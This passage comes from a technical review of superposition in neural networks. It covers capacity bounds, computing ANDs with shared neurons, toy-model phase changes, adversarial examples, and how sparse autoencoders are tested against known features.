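For the linear map, the random construction would need about 410,000 dimensions, more than the 28,000 needed to give each feature its own. The quadratic rule allows packing only when $d$ is far larger than $k$.

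These results are compatible because they rest on different requirements. Even a linear decoder avoids the square if one map doesn't have to handle every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of order $k \log d$ suffices with high probability for any fixed set of active features. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation avoids the square even when it must handle every combination. Language probably falls between random combinations and the worst case, because features that occur together in text aren't a random draw. If training gives related features positive overlaps, their cross-talk adds up more often than the random estimate allows.

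### What one layer can decode

A neuron in an MLP is a linear decoder followed by a threshold, which is set by the neuron's bias (a constant added to the reading). The sparse autoencoders that analysts train to find features work the same way. An attention head's queries, keys and values are purely linear readings. Basis pursuit is an optimization problem that no single layer can solve, but a stack of layers could approximate it by reading, thresholding, subtracting the features already found and reading again. Vompa builds this kind of refinement into a sparse autoencoder to get past the limits of linear reading. This shows that the idea can work as an analyst's tool, but not that transformers use it.

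The quadratic rule still applies to a neuron with a threshold if the layer must be correct on every input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves this for yes/no features. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so if it separates active from inactive cases, the linear reading had already separated them. The threshold does greatly reduce average error, as in the one-dimensional example. Since models are trained on average loss, $k \log d$ seems the more relevant rule for a single layer, though the layer may still fail on unusual inputs.

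A layer also doesn't have to read every feature, since its function is to compute new features from the old ones. An MLP with 16,384 neurons can take only 16,384 readings of a 4,096-dimensional stream, too few to give each of 28,000 features its own neuron.

### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

The simplest new feature is the AND of two yes/no features, such as "this text is French" and "this text is about law". One neuron can compute it as $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons.

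Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, share neurons between pairs. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, and never below zero.
3. To read the AND of features $A$ and $B$, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

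If there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.05, about 25 neurons are connected to both $A$ and $B$. If only $A$ and $B$ are active, all 25 output 1 and their average is 1. If $A$ and some other feature $C$ are active, only the neurons also connected to $C$ respond, about one in twenty, and the average is 0.05. Each further active feature adds about 0.05. With $A$ and four features other than $B$ active, the average is about 0.2, well below 1.

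These are typical readings, and with a sample of only 25 neurons, some pairs will have much larger errors. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for all pairs and all sparse inputs, Hänni and colleagues need on the order of $\log^8 d / \varepsilon^2$ neurons. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is very large even when there are few features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, $\log^8 d$ alone is about 25 billion. There are 500 billion pairs, so sharing still saves neurons. For 1,000 features, $\log^8 d$ is about 97 million, almost 200 times the number of pairs.

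If the input features are themselves packed, the layer can read them along their storage directions and feed the readings into the same construction. Each neuron then adds up the reading errors of all the features it is connected to, and the required width rises to order $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure $d^{2/3}$.)

Li and colleagues study a more direct design, with one threshold unit for each pair of features, reading along $w_A + w_B$. Without cross-talk, the reading is 0, 1 or 2, and the unit must distinguish 2 from 1. For 50 active features out of 6.25 million, their formulas give about 3,500 dimensions for reading every feature correctly and about 9,800 for computing every AND in this single step. Accuracy depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In a simulation with 1,024 active features, at a width 35 percent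 above the calculated minimum, a well-placed threshold got every pair right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, did so in 2 trials.

The errors also come in clumps, since one unusually high false reading can spoil the AND of that feature with every active feature. The average number of errors can therefore be large even when almost every trial has none, and keeping the average low takes more width than keeping the chance of any error low.

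### Chaining several steps

A deep network has to compute with features it has already computed, and small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues show that a threshold separating "active" from "inactive" readings isn't enough, because if the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features readable. They therefore require readings close to 0 or 1, and after each computing layer they insert a layer that rounds the values back. By their account, such a network of width $m$ can imitate yes/no circuits of width about $m^{1.5}$ and considerable depth, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch.

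They show that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a suitable linear map. To read the AND of $A$ and $B$, one adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for $A$ and $B$ have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. A successful probe for "French and about law" therefore doesn't show that training produced that feature.

### The limit on computed features

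Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes a much larger network than storing them. Storing $d'$ features takes a width of order $\log d'$ when few are active, but computing them takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ neurons and $d' \log d'$ parameters. A network with $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features.

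The proof compares the number of bits needed to specify a network's outputs with the number its parameters can hold. Suppose a network design must be able to output any $d'$ chosen ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. There are $d'!$ orders, and distinguishing them takes about $d' \log_2 d'$ bits. A fixed number of $m \times m$ matrices with a fixed number of bits per parameter holds only on the order of $m^2$ bits. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at 8 bits per parameter holds 134 million bits, enough to specify an ordered list of about 6 million outputs. That is far fewer than the billions of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in 4,096 dimensions.

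Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, with order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ neurons when at most two inputs are active. It restores exact values after each step, so errors don't build up.

Hänni and colleagues compute all $d' \approx d^2/2$ pairs with only about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons, apparently fewer than this limit allows. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to how results pass between stages, since Hänni and colleagues use approximate linear readings while Adler and Shavit threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues reply that exactness can't be the whole explanation, because a linear reading with an error below 1/2 becomes exact once it is thresholded. They attribute the difference to the tasks instead. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must be able to produce any requested list of pairs, whereas "all pairs" is one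 fixed function that doesn't require specifying which pairs to compute. Shi and colleagues' explanation seems the stronger one, and it also shows where the additional parameters are needed. To use a particular AND from Hänni and colleagues' layer, the next layer needs parameters for a direction that reads that pair.

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, including Adler and Shavit, found in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026) that the number of neurons matters too. They trained a classifier with eight hidden neurons to decide whether at least one of eight four-way ANDs was true, and it reached 78.7 percent accuracy. They then split each neuron into two, divided its input connections between the pair, kept the number of nonzero weights constant and continued training. Accuracy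 rose to 88.7 percent when they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4 percent when they kept the inputs of each AND together. Keeping those inputs together requires knowing the right grouping in advance, so the gain from random splits is better evidence that collisions inside shared neurons were limiting the small network's accuracy.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The best-known attempt to observe training doing so uses a toy model from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The model takes 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to output $x_i + \max(0, x_i)$ for each. It has only 50 neurons, plus a residual connection that carries the inputs past them. If each neuron handled one feature perfectly and the network ignored the other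 50, the average loss per active feature would be 0.083. The trained network did better, apparently by computing 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons. The paper calls this "compressed computation" and notes that the solution might not depend on sparse inputs as much as computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The model embeds its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and these overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each input mixed with a little of all the others. Algebraically, the neurons have to fit

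$$y = \max(0, x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains those small overlaps. Correcting the linear mixing lowers the loss without computing any additional nonlinear functions.

Their experiments support this reading. With $M$ set to zero, the network did no better than the 50-feature baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it, performance immediately fell back to the baseline. The advantage grew with the size of $M$ up to about 0.03, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions where $M$ was strongest. The account is incomplete, because weights they built by hand from $M$ alone beat the baseline but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single training runs. Even so, the original interpretation is hard to reconcile with the advantage disappearing at $M = 0$.

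In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes concentrated errors more heavily. An error of 0.5 on one feature adds as much squared loss as an error of 0.25 on each of four features (0.25 in both cases), but four times as much fourth-power loss (0.0625 against 0.0156). With the squared loss, their network learned only 50 of the 100 features. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the 50-feature solution's. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, produced the same kind of solution.

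Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights identify a feature by its set. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also built networks from artificial sets of five neurons with little overlap. These networks had only three adjustable numbers, and their loss was within 12 percent of the trained network's. The trained network's design closely resembles Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, but it computes continuous values and has no error-correcting layer. Its outputs are also systematically too small, which limits leakage into inactive features.

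The two papers share an author, Stefan Heimersheim, who also worked on the original model. Their findings are compatible, since the original network's advantage came from the mixing, while a similar network trained on a different objective does share neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains networks on the pairwise-AND task, identifies another problem with toy models whose hidden layer is narrower than their input. Such a layer must both compress the inputs and compute with them, so it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from mere compressed computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network also has this shape, with 50 neurons for 100 inputs.

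The fourth-power loss doesn't appear to be a general requirement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had earlier trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse features, and it shared neurons among features. Some neurons suppressed the false outputs that others caused. The solution that training reaches therefore depends on the task and the architecture as well as the loss. None of these experiments involves a language model.

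## Predicting when training packs features together

Overlapping directions can hold many readable features, but training may drop features instead of packing them together. The simplest network for studying which happens is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Its only task is to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then rebuild the list.

### The toy model

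The whole experiment takes four steps:

1. Draw $d$ feature values independently. Each value $f_i$ is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active on a share $p = 1 - S$ of inputs.
2. Compress them into $m$ numbers with a matrix $W$, so that $h = Wf$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the feature direction $w_i$.
3. Read them back with the same matrix transposed, add a bias for each feature, and replace negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU): $\hat f_i = \max(0, \langle w_i, h \rangle + b_i)$.
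4. Adjust $W$ and $b$ by gradient descent to reduce the average of $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

The network uses one matrix in both directions, so it reads each feature along the direction that stores it. The bias supplies an average value for features the network doesn't store, and a negative bias cancels small false readings. Training also sets the length of each $w_i$, and a length near 0 means the network has dropped that feature.

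Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the importances and the two sizes. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the results changed as follows:

| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| 0 (every feature always active) | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80 percent | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90 percent | All five, as a pentagon |

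Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved the same way. Overlap appeared first among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at higher sparsity. Without the ReLU, the network stored the $m$ most important features at every sparsity.

### Why the arrangement switches

Storing one more feature removes the error of leaving it out, but adds interference. When features are rare, most inputs that contain anything contain a single active feature. If that feature is $i$, with value $f$, and the biases are zero, the loss is

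$$I_i\big(f - |w_i|^2 f\big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} I_j \max\big(0, \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f\big)^2$$

for directions no longer than 1. The left-hand part vanishes when $w_i$ has length 1, which is the gain from storing the feature. The sum is the interference cost, and it contains only positive overlaps because the ReLU removes negative readings. Opposite directions therefore cost nothing until both features are active.

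The earlier example of two features in one dimension also shows when training packs features together if they differ in importance. Let their importances be 1 and $I$, where $I \le 1$, with the biases still at zero.

- With weights $(1, 0)$ the network drops feature 2. It loses $I f_2^2$ whenever that feature is active, and the average square of a value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is $Ip/3$.
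- With weights $(1, -1)$ the network stores both. It errs only when both are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$.

Packing has the lower loss when $p < 2I/(1+I)$. For $I = 0.1$ the boundary is at $p = 0.18$. At $p = 0.3$, the loss is 0.0100 from dropping the feature and 0.0165 from packing it, while at $p = 0.1$ the losses are 0.0033 and 0.0018. As $p$ falls past 0.18, the better of the two weights for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1. The loss is continuous there because the two curves cross, but its slope jumps.

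Elhage and colleagues tested this calculation by training ten networks at each point of a grid that varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 0.01 to 1. They discarded the worst network at each point and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same sharp boundaries as the calculation, which they call a phase change.

The calculation compares only the arrangements that someone thought to include. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with the original paper, in which Tom McGrath identified another arrangement for frequent features of high importance. Both features take the weight 0.707, so each output is half their sum. For equal importances, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. This is lower than the loss from dropping a feature at every $p$, and lower than the loss from opposite directions when $p$ exceeds 4/7. McGrath called this the "confused feature"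 regime because the network can't distinguish the two features.

Whether features share dimensions depends on the shape of their value distribution as well as their sparsity. In a related model with a quadratic loss and independent features of mean zero, Scherlis and colleagues found that features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a value divided by the square of its average square, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ on a share $p$ of inputs and otherwise 0 has kurtosis $1/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

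### Regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly, staying at 1/2 over a wide range where the features formed opposite pairs. Each feature's own share of a dimension also clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). The shapes occupied subspaces at right angles to each other, so each feature interfered with only a few others. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

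Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. The loss on inputs with one active feature resembles the energy in that problem. Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Below some frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the model dropped the remaining feature.

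"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that the shapes are partly peculiar to its toy model, and later work supports this. The ReLU model forms small shapes, whereas the quadratic loss used by Scherlis and colleagues favors one large block of overlapping features. The trade-off between gain and interference seems much more likely to carry over to other networks than specific shapes such as pentagons.

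Networks can also appear to use superposition because they haven't finished training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and found that features appeared to overlap even in networks with enough dimensions for all of them. Training them for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500 gave every feature its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

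### The switch in larger networks

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Although all features were equally frequent and important, narrow networks stored some and dropped the rest. The number of stored features always exceeded the width and rose steadily with it, until every feature had a direction.

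The same comparison of losses explains the transition. In their setup, active values have mean 1 and variance 1/3. A dropped feature adds about 0.0066 to the loss at any width. Storing every feature adds about $0.88/m$ per feature at width $m$, or 0.0088 at 100 dimensions and 0.0009 at 1,000. The two losses are equal near 130 dimensions, but this estimate is rough because the formula for stored features holds only well above the transition. In general, the critical width grows like $k \ln(d/k)$ for $k$ active features, the same growth as for sparse-recovery decoders.

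Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous, while Elhage and colleagues describe an abrupt one, but the two descriptions are compatible because they concern different quantities. In Guo and colleagues' narrow networks, the lengths still fell into two groups, one near zero and one well above it. So a single feature either has a direction or doesn't, while the share of features that have one changes gradually. When they made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to have directions in a narrow network, and storing all the features required a wider network.

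### Features that occur together

Everything so far assumes that features are active independently. Opposite directions suit features that never occur together. For features that do occur together, Elhage and colleagues found that training places them at right angles when there is enough room and side by side when there is less. With still less room, training merges them and stores only their sum.

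Prieto and colleagues tested richer correlations. They first gave a network 12 features arranged in a cycle, each most strongly correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the trained directions formed a circle that matched the correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they formed pairs of opposites, as in the original toy model, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension.

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, also favors the circle. To filter interference with a ReLU, a network must store each of the $d$ features as a direction with a length of about 1, so its squared weights add up to about $d$. A network that keeps only the $m$ strongest patterns of joint variation needs a total of $m$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 with the ReLU and 1,000 without it.

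Their networks trained on Wikipedia word lists behaved accordingly. Words with related meanings clustered at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance even though no month was at right angles to the others. Linear decoders can generally explain at most $m/d$ of the variance, but that limit doesn't apply here because it assumes uncorrelated features.

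When words are correlated, a word's context can be more informative than its own stored value. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the variance on real passages, but almost none when the word was the only input. In 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. One network can use both kinds of packing. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a score of 0.5, while 4,073 others reached that score only with a nonlinear decoder.

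A circle or a map in a network's vectors is not enough to show that its features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of two American cities, using pairs with no correlations. Its vectors arranged the cities as a map because the task requires coordinates, and a probe for those coordinates scored 0.98 on held-out cities.

### Few training examples

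The original toy model receives fresh random inputs throughout training. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) instead trains it on $T$ fixed examples, each rescaled to length 1. The data has 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so an example has about ten active features. The model has two dimensions to represent them.

With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the vectors for the $T$ training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network had stored the examples instead of the features. Only one example is present at a time, so a plane has room for all of them. With many examples, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

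Between these regimes, the loss on new inputs rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, a pattern called double descent. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor the paper's authors could explain the difference. In his further tests, the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times, regardless of sparsity, though this rule was less exact for wider networks. Changing the weight decay did not move the switch.

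Repeated examples can also compete with features for space. When Jermyn trained on 30,000 examples and included one of them five times, that example took a direction beside four features and displaced the fifth. An estimate based only on feature frequency would miss this.

### Overlap by accident

Features can share a neuron even when each could have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. The weights start out random, so each feature has some neuron that happens to respond to it most strongly. Training strengthens that connection, while either noise in the neurons or a penalty that favors few nonzero weights pushes the feature's other connections towards zero. Two features that start with the same strongest neuron can end up sharing it.

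Features can often share a neuron by chance alone. If each of 100 features picked one of 100 neurons at random, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs of features would share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of such pairs is still about 0.5. These figures describe the starting point, and training may separate some of these features.

Incidental polysemanticity requires individual coordinates to matter, and they don't in the residual stream or in the hidden vector of the original toy model. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden vector, features did align with neurons. As sparsity rose, single-feature neurons gave way to shared ones, although the researchers had to train 1,000 small networks per setting to find the best solution. Incidental polysemanticity therefore plausibly explains some shared MLP neurons, but it applies poorly to the residual stream. Shi and colleagues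 point out that to show a network packs features for lack of room, one has to recover more features than there are dimensions.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network err. Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference gives attackers an opening, because tiny changes to many overlapping features can all push the reading for feature $i$ the same way. If the total change has length $\delta$, the largest possible shift, before bias and ReLU, is

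$$\delta \sqrt{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2} .$$

For directions of length 1, this shift is $\delta$ when the feature has its own dimension, $1.41\delta$ in an opposite pair and $1.58\delta$ in a pentagon. The squared shift is $\delta^2$ divided by the feature's share of a dimension. As superposition formed in the toy model, vulnerability to attacks a tenth as long as the average input more than tripled. This vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

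Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition completely required attack vectors 80 percent as long as the input vector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis report that changing either superposition or robustness in toy models changes the other, and that adversarial training also reduces superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. The ResNet18 result doesn't show that changing superposition changes robustness, and there are established explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

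Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that small attacks can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer to pack. Elimadi trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions for 150,000 steps, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. Each attack was a tenth as long as the average input. At all four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, the models dropped more features with adversarial training than with ordinary training.

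In a further test, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The design nearly guarantees this striking match. With these values, an attack has a length of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite a weak feature completely, and dropping the feature adds little error because its square is at most 0.04. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because the effect appears there. Outside that range, both kinds of training drop most features or keep all of them. Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps, but the printed formula, $WW^\top$, compares the 20 dimensions with each other instead of the 100 features.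 The dropping of weak features is a reasonable explanation for the toy model, but nobody has yet shown that it explains Gorton and Lewis's result in ResNet18.

### What the toy model assumes

In the toy model, the experimenter writes the list of features and can compare every learned direction with it. No one has such a list for a language model. The predictions above require the width, the number of features, how often each feature is active and how much an error on it matters, but an analyst can look up only the width. The choice of features can also change how an analyst judges the same vectors. A network that merges two features has failed to distinguish them if the analyst counts them separately, but has lost nothing if the analyst counts them as one.

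The basic predictions also assume that features are independent and have equal or known frequencies. Features of text depend on each other at every level, from words that share a topic to grammatical properties that exclude each other. Prieto and colleagues' word lists have realistic correlations, but they leave out word order and everything a model computes from context. Prieto and colleagues also have no general rule for when a model will rely more on constructive interference than on filtering.

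The largest difference between the toy model and a language model may be the loss. The toy model's loss counts every error on every important feature, while a language model's loss depends only on its predictions of the next token. If two features have the same effect on all later predictions, storing them separately doesn't lower the loss. A feature that matters in only a few contexts may get little space, even if it occurs often.

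Sparsity also seems to encourage overlap in tasks other than pure reconstruction. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a series of artificial tasks with known features, using a hidden vector narrower than each task's feature list. Sparser features had higher overlap scores. However, the score depends on the length of the feature vectors as well as the angle between them, and longer vectors raise it. Sparser features tended to have longer vectors, so part of the increase may not reflect tighter packing.

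## Testing whether a language model packs its features

Anyone who wants to show that a language model uses superposition has to supply a list of its features and then defend it. The test takes five steps:

1. Propose features, such as "this text is French", or have an algorithm propose them.
2. Estimate each feature's direction at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12.
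3. Show that the directions outnumber the dimensions and overlap.
4. Show that a single decoder recovers every feature on the list to within a stated error.
5. Change the vector along some of these directions and check that the model's output changes as predicted.

The first four steps would establish superposition, and the fifth would show whether the model uses the features. Success at step 4 is stronger evidence than failure, because another decoder may recover a feature that the first one missed.

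### Six levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by what a researcher has shown:

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Represented | The vector carries some information about the feature | A decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the vector |
| 2. Accessible | A given kind of decoder can recover the feature | Its error stays within a stated tolerance |
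| 3. Identified | The estimated direction is the model's own | It matches the true direction, apart from sign and length |
| 4. Substitutable | A reconstruction can replace the vector | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| 5. Causally used | The feature affects behavior by the claimed route | Removing or adding it changes the output as predicted |
| 6. Mechanistically faithful | The account describes the model's actual computation | It predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to |

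A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. A decoder can recover a feature's value without revealing the direction that stores it, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's behavior while misrepresenting how the model produces it. Demonstrating superposition requires level 2 evidence for more features than the vector has dimensions, and level 3 evidence that their directions overlap. Reaching level 5 for ten features doesn't show how many others the model stores.

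In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested the Pythia models for more than a hundred yes/no properties, using probes that could read only a few neurons. As Shi and colleagues report, some single neurons detected French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. So detection, which is level 2 at best, came with a large causal effect only in the small model. In early layers, neurons that each responded to several unrelated phrases could jointly pick out a compound word. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but noted that proving it would require showing that the model has more features than neurons, which they didn't try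 to do.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates directions

Lists that people write by hand are short, so researchers turned to an algorithm that proposes features and estimates their directions at the same time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on vectors collected from a language model, often from hundreds of millions of tokens. For a vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \max(0,\ Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

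The entries of $z$, called latents, are estimates of feature values. The columns of $D$, each of length 1, are the candidate feature directions, and together they make up the autoencoder's dictionary. The step from $h$ to $z$ is what counts as the decoder here, although papers on sparse autoencoders usually give that name to $D$. In the standard version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, training reduces the average of

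$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the vector and the second penalizes large or numerous active latents.

The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show why this penalty can lead to the right directions. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, with value 2. Three latents along the true directions rebuild every vector exactly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Four latents along the positive and negative axes do too, but they need two latents for the vector $2w_2 = (-1, 1.73)$, at a penalty of $2.73\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower with the true directions.

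The penalty also makes the estimated values too small. If a feature has value 2 and its direction is already right, the loss for an estimate $z$ is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder returns 1.8. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents (TopK) or by learning a separate threshold for each latent (JumpReLU).

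The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so a dictionary with more latents than dimensions satisfies the first half of step 3 by design. The researcher still has to show that the latents are features of the model.

### The first large dictionaries

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and obtained latents that people could interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, but only roughly 12 million were ever active. Shi and colleagues report that some of these latents responded to security flaws in code, to flattery or to deception. Holding a latent at a chosen value changed the model's output in line with the latent's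 description, which meets level 5 for each latent tested. However, the researchers published selected successes and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand.

Twelve million is far more than the width of any residual stream, but it isn't necessarily the number of features. The Gemma Scope paper, which describes a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that even 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features, because many of the latents probably overlap in meaning.

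The most thorough causal tests concern much shorter lists of features. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each known attribute of the prompt, such as the order of the names, they estimated a direction by subtracting the average vector over all prompts from the average over prompts with that attribute. According to Shi and colleagues, reconstructions built from these directions preserved the model's behavior (level 4). Editing two attributes reproduced the effect of patching in a vector from a changed prompt (level 5). But the few attributes that define one task can't outnumber the model's dimensions, and showing superposition requires evidence of causal use for a list of features that does.

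### Tests with known answers

Artificial data allows a direct check of level 3. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with the same number of latents. When all features were equally frequent, two common designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. But Shi and colleagues report that only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an inner product above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in language, recovery ranged from 7 to 43 percent across designs.

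Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes two complications that text is likely to have: features that tend to occur together, and features that imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". None of the five autoencoder designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. One design, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the vectors well by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features' directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement because its features are linear directions by construction. However, they trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so even an ideal autoencoder could have given only a quarter of the features their own latent.

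Researchers partly know which features to expect in a model trained on a board game. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from move records. Shi and colleagues report that the best autoencoders scored 0.48 for detecting board properties with single latents, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the same vectors. Autoencoders for an untrained transformer scored 0.11. The autoencoders therefore recovered some of the information about the board that the model had learned, but missed much of what linear probes could read. A related test rebuilt the board from latents at the first layer. Its score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, which a program can get right without looking at the model by always guessing the opening position.

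### Controls with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much the usual scores depend on learning the directions at all. In one control they fixed the dictionary at its random starting values, and in another they fixed the reading matrix $U$ instead. In a third, they allowed the dictionary directions to move only as long as each kept an inner product of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Shi and colleagues give the following scores:

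| Test | Controls | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Does a written description of a latent predict when it is active? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can one latent detect a named concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Do edits to latents change the intended answers? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

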